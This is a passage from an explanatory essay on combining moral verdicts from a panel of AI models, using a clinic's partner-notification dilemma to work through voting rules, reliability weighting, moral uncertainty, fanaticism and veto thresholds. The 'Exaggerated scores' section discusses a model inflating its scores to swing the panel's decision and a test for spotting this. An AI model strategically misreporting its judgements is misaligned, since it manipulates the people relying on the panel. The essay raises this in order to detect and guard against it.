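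Noothigattu and colleagues noticed the same weakness in Borda points. They thought it especially serious for a system that meets many different sets of options, because its choices could be glaringly inconsistent. The problem disappears under their assumption of one shared scale of merit with random noise around it, because removing losing options then never changes the Borda winner. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends Noothigattu and colleagues' finding that common rules agree under an assumption of this kind to two looser definitions of what makes one option better than another. The clinic's split panel doesn't fit the assumption well, so the clinic should settle its list of options and its rule before it sees any verdicts, and check whether removing a hopeless option changes the result.

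### Voting on reasons

So far the models have voted only on what to do. A clinic that has to explain itself to patients may want the panel's reasons as well, and majorities can be inconsistent there even when every model is consistent. Suppose that telling the partner now is right if, and only if, the partner is in danger and the duty to warn outweighs confidentiality. Three models vote:

| Model | Is the partner in danger? | Does the duty to warn outweigh confidentiality? | Tell the partner now? |
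|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each system's row is consistent, but the panel's row at the bottom is not. The panel accepts both premises and accepts that together they require telling the partner, but it votes against telling. Legal scholars found this problem in courts with several judges, and *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls its general form the discursive dilemma.

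List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group judges at least two separate claims, as well as the claim that both are true. Each member answers on every claim, without contradiction, and accepts whatever follows from their answers. No procedure can guarantee that the group's answers will meet the same conditions if it allows every such combination of members' answers, treats members equally and settles each claim by the same rule, using only the votes on that claim. A panel that wants consistent reasons must therefore sometimes overrule the votes on at least one claim.

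The usual ways out are to vote on the premises and derive the action, or to vote on the action and ignore the premises. Here the former means telling the partner and the latter means not telling. They also make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models judges each premise correctly 70% of the time, with all errors independent:

| Situation | Voting on premises leads to telling | Voting on the conclusion leads to telling |
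|---|---|---|
| Both premises are true, so telling is right | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one premise is true, so telling is wrong | 16.9% | 11.4% |

When both premises are true, a model votes to disclose only if it judges both correctly, which happens 49% of the time. Voting on the conclusion is therefore more cautious about disclosure, and in this case it blocks the right action more than half the time. Voting on each premise instead lets one model's better judgement of the danger correct another's mistake.

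Premise voting also lets the clinic send each question to a suitable judge. Whether the partner is in danger is a medical matter, so a doctor's answer could replace the vote on it. Another advantage of premise voting is that it leaves reasons the clinic can apply to the next patient. List and Pettit point out that a group with a lasting purpose keeps facing questions that its earlier judgements bear on, so if it votes on each one in isolation, it will eventually contradict itself.

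But premise voting can impose an action that nobody supports. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet every premise passes by two to one. If the clinic's panel split this way, the agent would break a confidence against the advice of every model it consulted.

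Someone also has to write the premises, and the two in the table leave out the chance that the patient will tell the partner within 48 hours, which is much of the difference between D and P. A model that opposes D for that reason has no premise to vote against, so it has to misreport its view or appear irrational. For an action as serious as disclosure, the clinic could reasonably require majorities for both premises and for the conclusion, and treat a mismatch as a sign that a premise is missing.

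*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the dilemma can't arise if the voters can be placed in a single order where, for every claim, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. This might be true of a panel whose members differed only in how much weight they gave to privacy. The majority would then agree with the middle model on every claim, and that model's views are consistent. Models A, B and C can't be ordered this way, because B and C oppose telling for unrelated reasons.

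Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, tried a version of premise voting on 600 contested disputes from the Reddit forum that several of the earlier studies used. GPT-5.1 read each comment and recorded whether it implied that the poster had caused harm, had meant to, had shown empathy and had apologised. It also rated the comment's reasoning from 1 to 5 in five respects. Good justification and careful deliberation raised a comment's weight on harm and intent, while clear principles and fairness raised its weight on empathy and apology. Signs of bias reduced both weights. The weights ran from 2 to 50, so one excellent comment could outvote 24 very poor ones.

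The system used a logic solver to find the answers that conflicted least with the weighted comments. The researchers placed no constraints between the four questions, so the solver's answer to each was the weighted majority. A fixed rule then turned the answers into a verdict. For example, intentional harm always made the poster the guilty party.

The system's verdict differed from the forum's official verdict in 372 of the 600 disputes, mostly by blaming posters whom the forum had cleared. Three reviewers agreed with the system on 86% of a sample of 50. This is limited evidence for premise voting, because the forum takes its official verdict from the most popular comment, not from a majority of comments. The system also changed the weights and the rule when it moved to premises, so the study can't show which change mattered. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that their four questions leave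 out consent, proportionality and unequal power, which would be among the first things to ask about in the clinic.

### Weighting models by estimated reliability

Munir and colleagues weighted each comment by the quality of its argument. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, instead estimates how reliable each model is from its scores alone, with no answer key.

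The researchers took 42,501 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and had GPT-4o mini shorten them to about 100 words. Each model scored each dilemma from 0 to 1 for acceptability from five moral standpoints, such as deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, and utilitarianism, which judges them by total benefit. The method assumes that behind the scores on each dilemma and standpoint lies a hidden answer, acceptable or unacceptable. It describes each model by the average and spread of its scores in each of those two groups. Nobody knows which cases belong in which group, so the method alternates between two steps:

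1. Using the current description of each model, calculate the probability that each case is acceptable, given all the scores it received. Every case starts at 50%.
2. Using those probabilities as weights, recalculate each model's average and spread for acceptable and unacceptable cases.

The method starts with the assumption that every model's scores average 0.8 on acceptable cases and 0.2 on unacceptable ones, then revises these estimates until they settle. A model gains influence if its scores for the two groups are far apart and vary little within each group.

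In the published estimates for a four-model panel, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.66 on cases the method classed as acceptable and 0.42 on the others, while Llama 2 13B averaged 0.53 and 0.40. By the paper's formula, a score of 0.8 from GPT-4o mini makes acceptability about 25 times as likely as unacceptability, and the same score from Llama 2 13B makes it about 15 times as likely. If both models give 0.8, the method multiplies the two figures and gets odds of about 380 to 1. Multiplying is correct only if the models err independently, so on a panel with overlapping errors the combined odds will be far too extreme.

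Yuan and colleagues tested the new method by adding a fake model that gave every case a 0 or a 1 at random. Under plain averaging, the fake model agreed with the collective verdict more than any real one did, because its extreme scores outweighed the moderate scores of the rest. Its agreement, on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 100, was between 72 and 81 across the five standpoints. Under the new method it was between 42 and 56, and the real models' results hardly changed. In a clinic that averages scores, one model that tends to answer 0 or 100 could therefore decide most cases.

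They also retrained part of Llama 2 13B, the model that agreed least with the others, to bring it closer to the consensus. Its agreement on deontology rose from 38 to 59 with four models on the panel, but only from 39 to 45 with a fifth model added. On a panel of four Llama models that agreed weakly to begin with, retraining the outlier slightly reduced its agreement. The researchers see this as a strength because the method didn't invent a consensus where none existed.

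This method does not measure whether a model is right. It infers the hidden answers from the panel's own scores, so a "reliable" model is one that fits the pattern in those scores. Suppose four models overlook coercion and a fifth detects it. On cases involving coercion, the fifth gives low scores to actions that the method has classed as acceptable. Its average scores for acceptable and unacceptable actions move closer together, so its influence shrinks and the consensus moves further from the truth. Near-copies do well because their scores confirm each other. In the clinic, models 1, 2 and 3 could be rated highly reliable over a year of cases just because they resemble one another, while models 4 and 5 could lose influence for consistently giving more weight to privacy.

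This has happened on tasks with known answers, where a standard method of the same general kind slightly lowered the accuracy of Kohli's nine-model panel. In a comparison on 400 cases in Yuan and colleagues' own appendix, the collective verdict matched human annotators' verdicts only 56% of the time for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism, compared with about 50% for coin tosses. It did better, at 68% and 78%, on the cases that the annotators found clearest, but a panel helps least on those cases.

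The researchers reply that the objection mistakes the goal of their framework, which puts "coherence over correctness". They argue that everyday dilemmas rarely have an objectively correct answer, and that people facing them often want a point of reference more than the truth. They also distinguish a plausible minority view from poor performance, by which they mean a systematic divergence that probably comes from misunderstanding a concept.

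The reply describes the scores accurately, but it removes the main reason for the weights. If a dissenting model isn't more likely to be wrong, it is unclear why its dissent should count for less. The method also can't distinguish a misunderstanding from a minority view, since both appear as consistent distance from the rest. Successful retraining doesn't show which one it was, because a model can learn to imitate a shared prejudice as well as a shared insight.

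The example of the random voter suggests a narrower use that avoids the objection. The clinic can repeat cases and shuffle the options to identify a model whose scores carry little information, then reduce its weight. It should not change the weight of a model that gives the same unpopular answer every time.

### Whether AI votes should count at all

Baum and Slavkovik argue that voting only moves the moral decisions somewhere else. The clinic can count votes without deciding who is right about confidentiality, but somebody still has to choose the procedure, decide who has standing to take part, and decide how to elicit and measure their views. The clinic's result has depended on all of these choices. Merging near-copies, clarifying "moral acceptability" and listing W each changed either the scores or the winner.

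Voting also raises the question of which matters should be put to a vote. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that some matters should be up to a particular individual, whatever the group prefers. A patient could say that whether to tell their partner about their diagnosis is such a matter. The clinic could answer that the partner's health is also at stake, but that is a moral argument, and the clinic has to make it before it can justify holding a vote.

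Another objection applies only to AI voters. Majority rule among citizens is justified partly because each of them has to live with the result and has an equal claim to influence it. The models don't have to live with the clinic's policy, and even if AI systems have interests of their own, anyone arguing for their vote would still have to explain what interest they have in this patient's infection. So a majority of models has no democratic authority over the patient or the partner. Its votes can matter only as evidence of what is right, or as a stand-in for the people whose views should count.

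The proposal by Noothigattu and colleagues is stronger on this point because every vote in it traces back to a person. The researchers used about 14 choices from each visitor to the Moral Machine website to estimate how much weight that person gave to each of 23 features, such as the number of victims and whether they were crossing legally. They averaged the weights across everyone, and the car picks the outcome that scores best. On 3,000 test dilemmas, averaging the weights gave the same result as a Borda count over a sample of the individual models 98% of the time with two options and 95% with ten.

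"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" proposes that a self-driving car resort to the vote only after exhausting every technical option and legal rule. It argues that much of the noise from careless answers on the Moral Machine website should cancel out across so many people, but acknowledges that many visitors were probably poorly informed and that features such as gender and profession may not belong in the decision. In a later project with a food charity, some of the same researchers instead had a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff vote, and reported that these voters took much more care.

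Using real people's votes doesn't guarantee a fair result. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, 2023) summarises an analysis of this averaging method for a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. Even if everyone answers truthfully, the minority gets its way less often than its size would suggest. For example, with two features and group preferences that point in directions 90 degrees apart, averaging gives a 30% minority about 26% of the decisions on which the groups disagree. At 150 degrees it gets about 12%, because the two sets of weights largely cancel and leave the majority's direction. The majority can also get its way on every decision by exaggerating its preferences, if the groups are unequal enough in size and their preferences are not too far apart.

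Choosing one voter at random to make each decision would give the minority its proportional share of influence and give nobody a reason to exaggerate. Feffer doubts that people would accept being at the mercy of a stranger, and a patient would probably be just as reluctant to let a randomly chosen model decide.

Replacing the human voters with AI models keeps most of these problems and removes the link to identifiable people. It also reduces more than a million voters to five, whose errors overlap too much to cancel out as Noothigattu and colleagues hoped. But the clinic gets voters that can read the whole case. A score built from 23 fixed features cannot account for the notice leaving out the patient's name, and that fact alone moved model 4's score for D from 5 to 40.

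The two approaches can be combined. The clinic could survey patients and their partners on a set of realistic cases, ask the models to predict how those people would vote on a new one, and check the predictions against survey answers it had held back. It would need to check contested cases separately, because Russo and colleagues found that models' own verdicts differed most from people's in those cases. The clinic would still have to decide how much say patients should have relative to partners, because one group may far outnumber the other among those who reply.

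## Weighing how strongly each view favours an option

In a vote between telling the partner now (D) and giving the patient 48 hours (P), model 1's vote for D cancels model 4's vote for P. But after the clinic's tests, model 1 scored D only 10 points above P, while model 4 scored P 40 points above D. A rule that uses these gaps has to compare them, and a point from one model may not be worth the same as a point from another.

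Philosophers have studied a one-person version of this problem, called moral uncertainty, in which someone knows all the relevant facts but is unsure which moral view is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe it with two kinds of number. A credence is the person's degree of belief in a moral theory, from 0 to 1. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, by that theory's own measure.

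Suppose one of the clinic's doctors is unsure which of two moral views is right. The first gives the options the same scores as model 1, with D at 70, P at 60 and saying nothing (W) at 20. The second gives them the same scores as model 4, with D at 40, P at 80 and W at 50. The credence the doctor needs in the first view before telling the partner now becomes the better choice ranges from just over 50% to about 84%, depending on the method.

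### Following the most credible theory

The simplest method is to act on the theory with the highest credence, so the doctor tells the partner once credence in the first view passes 50%. Its main advantage is that nobody has to compare the two views' scores.

If someone follows the theory they find most likely, the result depends on what counts as a single theory. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If the utilitarian share is split evenly between ten slightly different versions, each has 9%, so egoism becomes the favourite. The person must then do something they are 90% sure is wrong. Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this, but it still ignores how much is at stake on each view.

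Gustafsson (2022), who had earlier co-written a defence of the method, gives a stronger objection in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. In his example, a person has equal credence in two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise their credence in one of them to 60%. They will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 by the favoured theory and 1 by the other, and a safe option, worth 4 by both. If they follow the most credible theory, they will take the bold option whichever theory the argument supports.

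If the first theory is correct, the argument has a 60% chance of favouring it, so always being bold has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always being safe gives 4. The figures are the same if the second theory is correct. The person is therefore following a plan that is worse according to every theory they find credible, and they could have worked this out beforehand. The calculation never compares one theory's units with another's, so a defender can't dismiss it by saying that such comparisons are meaningless. The stakes in this example depend on which theory the argument favours, which may seem contrived, but Gustafsson also gives a longer version without that feature.

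### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The leading alternative multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory and adds up the results:

expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum over all theories of (credence × choiceworthiness)

If c is the doctor's credence in the first view, D has an expected choiceworthiness of 70c + 40(1 − c), and P has 60c + 80(1 − c). D scores higher when 10c is greater than 40(1 − c), that is, when c exceeds 80%.

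The best argument for this method is that people already treat factual uncertainty this way. A small chance of disaster can be a good reason to avoid an action, and MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat a small chance of grave wrongdoing differently. In one of their examples, Susan must decide how to use a medicine but is unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Two options are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. The third looks like the sensible choice even though she is certain that another option is better, but someone who always follows one theory would never choose it.

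The main objection is that the sum needs a common unit. Utilitarianism counts everyone's wellbeing equally, while prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. MacAskill and colleagues show that treating the saving of a life as equally valuable on both views doesn't give a single exchange rate between them. Suppose a drug gives a patient nine more years, which utilitarianism counts as 9 units. If prioritarianism values a life by the square root of its length, those years are worth √25 − √16 = 1 unit for a 16-year-old and √73 − √64, or about 0.54 units, for a 64-year-old. The exchange rate is therefore 9 to 1 for the first patient and about 17 to 1 for the second.

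MacAskill and colleagues believe that some comparisons between theories are still meaningful, because the theories describe amounts of the same thing on one universal scale. Gustafsson replies that the problem remains, because a universal scale allows endless versions of utilitarianism that rank everything identically but multiply all the values by different numbers, and the usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favour one version over the others. Even so, he concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness may be the best method available. Someone who picks an arbitrary exchange rate and sticks to it will at least never follow a plan that every theory rates as worse than another plan.

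### Giving each theory equal influence

If no exchange rate is correct, a fair compromise might be to give equally credible theories the same influence. MacAskill and colleagues propose doing this by equalising the variance of their scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and each score becomes:

standardised score = (score − mean score) / standard deviation

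Scores under the doctor's first view have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 21.6, so D becomes 0.93 and P becomes 0.46. Scores under the second have a mean of 56.7 and a standard deviation of 17.0, so D becomes −0.98 and P becomes 1.37. The gap between D and P is now about five times as large under the second view as under the first, so D wins only if the first view has more than about 84% credence.

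The philosopher Ted Lockhart suggested lining up each theory's best and worst scores instead. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to theories that sort nearly everything into two classes. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that puts every lie in the worst class, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst case is ten billion people living in agony. Lockhart's method makes one lie as bad as all that agony, so Sophie may not lie even to a murderer at the door. Equalising the variance gives the two-class theory a smaller range, because so many of its scores are at the ends.

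A formal argument also supports using variance. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence on the choice, so a natural measure of a theory's influence is how far its scores are from being all equal. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation.

Equalising scores within one decision hides differences in how much that decision matters. A theory that scores three options 51, 50 and 49 gets as much influence as one that scores them 100, 50 and 0. With only two options, every theory that prefers one of them ends up with the same gap between their scores. The more credible side therefore always wins, and Gustafsson's objection applies in full.

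The result also depends on how finely the options are divided. If the doctor lists W twice, once with a note in the chart and once without, the first view needs about 86% credence instead of 84%. MacAskill and colleagues would give each option a size, so that the two versions of W together have the size of the original. Gustafsson cites a reviewer's complaint that they don't justify these sizes independently.

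### Theories that only rank the options

Some theories rank options without measuring how much better one is than another. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask whether the first gap is larger than the second. For such theories, MacAskill proposed in 2016 multiplying each theory's Borda points by its credence. In the doctor's case, the first view puts D one point ahead of P and the second puts P two points ahead of D, so D scores higher than P only when the first view has more than two-thirds of the credence.

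The case for Borda points is clearest when every theory ranks the same option first or second. Julia, a judge, is very confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks convicting first, then a retrial, then acquittal. She has 34% credence in one that ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then convicting, and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then convicting. If she follows the most credible theory, she convicts a man she believes is innocent. Borda points favour the retrial, because none of the theories ranks it last.

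Giving a theory more credence should not lead to a worse result by that theory's own ranking. Borda scoring also meets this condition, but any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner (the option that beats every other head to head) can violate it. In one example, a military commander uses such a rule, and it recommends heavier weapons. She then hears new arguments for a theory that ranks heavier weapons above bombing a factory, and her credence in that theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4. The rule now recommends bombing the factory. D is the Condorcet winner on the clinic's panel, but this problem is a reason not to treat that status as decisive, especially if the clinic expects to revise its weights.

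Ethical theories may differ too much for any single rule to weigh them all. Tarsney notes in *Vive la Différence?* that some theories only sort options into permissible and impermissible, while others measure several values that don't combine into one number. He tentatively favours merging similar theories first and then combining the results in stages, as the least bad approach.

In an earlier reply to MacAskill, Tarsney made two objections to Borda points. Equal steps between ranks give a theory strengths of preference that it doesn't have, and assigning sizes to options may make the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. Lee Elkin has suggested approval voting instead. Each theory approves or rejects each option, and the option with the most credence behind its approvals wins. This suits theories that only sort options, but when models give scores, the result can depend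 heavily on the cut-off. If the clinic's models approve everything they score at 60 or more, P wins by five approvals to three. If the cut-off is 65, D wins by three to two.

### A parliament of delegates

Newberry and Ord describe a more elaborate method. The doctor imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the doctor's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that a lottery will pick the winning option, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group of delegates could win such a lottery, so the larger groups have a reason to offer it concessions. In fact the option with the most votes wins, which stops an unpopular option from winning by luck. The delegates can be mistaken about the lottery because they are imaginary.

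Suppose the doctor has 60% credence in the first view. Without a deal, the lottery gives D a 60% chance and P a 40% chance. On the first view, this lottery is worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66, so that view's delegates won't settle for P, which is worth 60 to them. On the second view, the lottery is worth only 56, so that view's delegates have good reason to look for a deal. The most useful result of the method here is that they could propose an option that wasn't on the original list, such as giving the patient 24 hours and then notifying the partner automatically. If this option is worth 68 on the first view and 70 on the second, both sets of delegates will prefer it to the lottery.

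A parliament can also find compromises without an exchange rate. Suppose two theories have equal credence and favour opposite extremes, so that each extreme is worth 100 under one theory and 10 under the other. A compromise is worth 60 under both. An even lottery between the extremes is worth only 55 under each theory, so both sides accept the compromise. Maximising expected choiceworthiness selects the compromise only if one unit of the second theory is worth between 0.8 and 1.25 units of the first, and otherwise selects one of the extremes.

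Newberry and Ord acknowledge serious problems. If the parliament decides one case at a time, its choices can cycle or form a sequence that every theory rates as worse than another sequence. Considering all future decisions together avoids this problem, but nobody could work out the result. The rules of debate and voting are also largely undecided, and settling them may be "roughly equivalent to solving the problem of ideal governance". A clinic could calculate a simple bargain from its models' scores, as above. It shouldn't assume that letting the models negotiate would give the same result, because in real discussions the models that seldom changed their answers had a large advantage.

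### From theories to models

People can work out what a moral theory implies from its principles, and the answer stays the same, but a language model's answer may change between runs. Its scores also reflect an unknown mixture of moral views, factual guesses and habits. Model 1 therefore doesn't represent a duty to warn in the way the doctor's first view might.

The weights also have a different meaning. A credence of 20% means the doctor thinks the theory has a one-in-five chance of being right. Giving each of five models a weight of 20% reflects only the clinic's decision to use five models and treat them equally. The clinic could instead weight the models by how much independent information each one adds, if its aim is to find the right answer, or by how many people hold the views each one expresses, if its aim is to treat people fairly.

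The scores are the hardest part to carry over. A theory's numbers can get their meaning from how it treats risk, and the clinic can test a model in a similar way. If model 1's scores measure strength, it should be indifferent between P for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of D and a 20% chance of W, because 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60. If it strongly prefers one of these, its scores are little more than a ranking. Passing the test shows that a model's own points have a consistent size, but not that they are the same size as another model's.

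The clinic can still check whether its decision depends on the units. With equal weights, P wins on both the raw and the standardised scores:

| Model | Raw scores for D, P, W | Standardised scores for D, P, W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (each) | 70, 60, 20 | 0.93, 0.46, −1.39 |
| 3 | 65, 63, 20 | 0.75, 0.66, −1.41 |
| 4 | 40, 80, 50 | −0.98, 1.37, −0.39 |
| 5 | 35, 80, 50 | −1.07, 1.34, −0.27 |
| Total | 280, 343, 160 | 0.56, 4.29, −4.85 |

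The raw gaps suggest that this result is secure. Models 1, 2 and 3 together score D 22 points above P, while models 4 and 5 together score P 85 points above D. D would win only if a point from the first three models were worth almost four times as much as a point from the other two. The clinic doesn't know the true exchange rate, if there is one, but it would need a good reason to assume a ratio that high.

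For regular use, the clinic could have each model score the same 200 past cases, calculate the standard deviation of each model's scores once, and divide all that model's later scores by it. It shouldn't equalise the scores afresh in every case, because this would turn trivial preferences into strong ones. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively rejected equalising theories over all conceivable options, partly because nobody could do the calculation. A panel can avoid this problem because its members can quickly score many real cases. The exchange rate would then stay constant, as Gustafsson's argument requires, although it would depend on which 200 cases the clinic had chosen.

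### When one score outweighs all the others

A well-known weakness of adding up scores is that one extreme score can outweigh all the others. Suppose that, on a scale without limits, four models score an act 10 points better than not acting, and a fifth scores it 1,000 points worse. The total is 40 − 1,000 = −960, so the fifth model alone decides against the act. The median, which is the middle score when all five are in order, is +10 and favours acting, as the other four models do.

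Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 1% credence in a theory of strict duties that scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The expected scores are about −101 for the left room and −12 for the right, so the robot enters the right room, even though the theory it is almost certain of favours the left.

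Szabo and colleagues then define fanaticism precisely. A rule is fanatical at a given level of credence if, whatever theories and options it starts with, someone could add theories with no more than that much credence that would determine the ranking on their own. They prove the following results, all of which assume that the theories already share a common unit:

| Rule | Credence that added theories need to take control |
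|---|---|
| Highest expected choiceworthiness | Any amount above zero |
| Best worst-case score (maximin) | Any amount above zero |
| Highest trimmed mean, which drops up to a share k of the credence at each end | More than k |
| Highest median | No amount below 50% is enough |

The drawback of the median's resistance is that any theory with more than half the credence overrides all the others, whatever is at stake. In the clinic, the median score is 65 for D and 63 for P, so D wins, and it would still win if models 4 and 5 both lowered their scores for D to 0. A trimmed mean that drops each option's highest and lowest scores is less extreme and favours P by about 68 to 58. Szabo and colleagues also lean towards moderate trimming as a compromise.

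MacAskill and colleagues answer that fanaticism also arises under factual uncertainty, when there is a tiny chance of an enormous benefit or loss. They expect one solution to work for both kinds of uncertainty, but don't think anyone has found a fully satisfactory one. They also suggest that a theory with absolute prohibitions may only rank options. Its objection to lying would then change an option's Borda score by a limited amount instead of adding an infinite penalty. A clinic can choose what kind of answer its models give, so it has less reason than a philosopher to accept scores of any size.

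Ignoring every extreme score would still be a mistake. The fifth model may be the only one that took into account that the partner has been violent and that a notice could therefore endanger the patient. If acting is 1,000 points worse than not acting when the objection is right, and 10 points better when it is wrong, the objection should be followed whenever it has more than about a 1% chance of being right. Taking the median would discard it at any probability below one half.

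The clinic should therefore find out why the model gave the extreme score before choosing between the sum and the median. It can repeat the question in new conversations, check any fact the model relied on, and look up how often the model's past alarms were justified. A model that gives scores like this every week and is nearly always wrong might not reach even 1%, but one that has done so twice, with good reason both times, deserves a closer look, even though two cases prove little.

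### Exaggerated scores

Voting theorists worry about dishonest voters. MacAskill and colleagues set this worry aside for moral theories, because a person who misstates a theory's ranking is only deceiving themselves. A clinic consulting several AI models can't set it aside, because the score a model gives may not match its other judgements.

In the clinic's case, model 1 could make D win on the raw totals by exaggerating. If it reported 100 for D and 0 for P, the totals would be 310 for D and 283 for P. Equalising the variance within the case protects better against this. Model 1 alone could not have put D ahead of P on the standardised scores by exaggerating, although models 1 and 2 together could have.

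A model could have an incentive to exaggerate if its training or instructions reward it when its preferred option is chosen, or if its supplier benefits from a particular decision. It would also need information about, or a guess at, how the clinic combines the scores. A model can habitually give extreme scores without any such incentive, and these can sway an average just as much, as the random voter in Yuan and colleagues' experiment did.

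To tell these apart, the clinic could give the model the same cases twice, telling it only once that the panel's scores will be averaged. If the scores are more extreme when the model is told about the averaging, it is probably responding to an incentive. If they are equally extreme either way, the model is more likely to be miscalibrated, meaning that its numbers are too large for the strength of its judgement. Dividing the model's scores by their standard deviation across the 200 past cases would correct a consistent fault of this kind, but it wouldn't stop a model from exaggerating more than usual in a new case to sway the result.

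A bounded scale only partly limits both problems. On a scale from 0 to 100, the objection of 1,000 points shrinks to at most 100, which still outweighs four preferences of 10. The other four would win only if the maximum gap were below 40. A tight limit also prevents a model from distinguishing a bad act from a catastrophic one, since both get the lowest score.

A fixed budget of points is more flexible. The clinic could show each model the week's twenty cases together and give it 100 points to divide among them. A model could give 40 to this patient's case, leaving 60 for the other nineteen. Newberry and Ord's delegates face a similar trade-off when they consider several decisions together, because they can use their bargaining power on the ones that matter most to them. Under a budget, a model gains nothing by habitually reporting large numbers, and one that exaggerates in one case loses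 influence in others.

Budgets don't suit urgent cases, which can't wait for the rest of the week's list. A model that can predict the others' votes may also save its points for close cases instead of important ones. Giving every model the same budget assumes that their concerns are equally strong each week. If four models see only routine cases and the fifth finds a real emergency, the budget limits the fifth just as it would limit a model that exaggerated its concerns.

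### Weights that change with the case

The methods so far keep a theory's credence fixed while the options change. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the credence should depend on the circumstances. A theory that judges acts by their consequences is less useful when there is no time to predict them, and a rule-based theory is less useful in situations its rules don't cover.

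Their example is a robot in a burning hospital during a military blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many people if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory of duties. It has little time to predict how long the blockade will last, so for the left room it multiplies utilitarianism's credence by 0.1, which reduces it from 0.60 to 0.06. The duty theory's credence is still 0.40. Rescaled to add up to 1, the two credences are about 13% and 87%. For the right room they stay at 60% and 40%, because saving the patient doesn't depend on a difficult forecast.

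Using different weights for different options can lead a robot to choose an option that every theory rates as worse. In another version, one theory scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and a second scores them 4 and 3, so both rate the left room one point higher. Suppose the first theory has 60% of the credence for the left room but only 13% for the right, and the second theory has the rest. The left room then gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the right room gets 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot enters the right room.

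Szabo and Modgil defend this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. At Berkeley, for example, women had a higher admission rate than men in most of the largest departments but a lower one overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted a smaller share of applicants. Szabo and Modgil take the reversal as evidence that rules for combining theories shouldn't ignore context.

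The comparison doesn't justify entering the right room, which wins only because the second theory gives both rooms higher scores and has more weight in that room. If that theory scored the rooms 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, its preference would be just as strong, but the left room would win by 1 to 0. The method therefore needs the theories to share a zero point as well as a unit, which is even harder to establish for language models. It may also count the same uncertainty twice if a theory is given less credence because its forecasts are doubtful, since a theory that evaluates acts by their expected consequences already accounts for that doubt.

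The clinic can use the sound part of the proposal by varying a model's weight between cases but keeping it the same for every option within a case. If nobody can estimate how likely this patient is to tell the partner, the clinic could give less weight to models whose scores depend heavily on that estimate.

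## Giving some models the power to block

When the clinic adds up scores, enough support for telling the partner now (D) can outweigh any objection. A veto lets objections block D regardless of how much support it has, so the clinic has to decide how many objections are enough to block an action and what the agent should do instead.

A veto works much like a supermajority requirement. If any one of five models can block an action, the action needs all five approvals, and if blocking takes two models, the action needs four. The rules can give different results when a model returns no verdict, because a missing answer counts against the action under a supermajority but not under a veto. A designer can also limit a veto to certain kinds of objection.

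### How safety engineers set the number

Designers of emergency shutdown systems face a similar choice. In a k-out-of-n system, the plant shuts down when at least k of its n devices activate. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a pipeline with two safety valves, one after the other. Both are normally open, and closing either one stops the flow, so the pair is a one-out-of-two system. In an emergency, it fails only if both valves stick open, but the flow also stops needlessly if either valve closes by mistake.

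In a worked example from Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), a single device fails to respond to 3.3% of emergencies. A one-out-of-two pair, in which either device can trigger a shutdown, fails to respond to only 0.14% but causes twice as many needless shutdowns.

In a two-out-of-two system, both devices must call for the shutdown, so a false alarm from one doesn't trigger it. But this doubles the risk of missing a real danger, according to Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems*, because a fault in either device can prevent a shutdown. A two-out-of-three system needs a third device, but it keeps working if one device raises a false alarm or misses a real danger, as GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains.

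In general, a k-out-of-n system tolerates n − k devices that miss a danger and k − 1 devices that raise a false alarm, according to *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching material for a textbook on safety systems. The last three rows below apply this rule to a panel of five models, where an objection counts as an alarm.

| Alarms needed | Devices that can miss a danger | Devices that can raise a false alarm |
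|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
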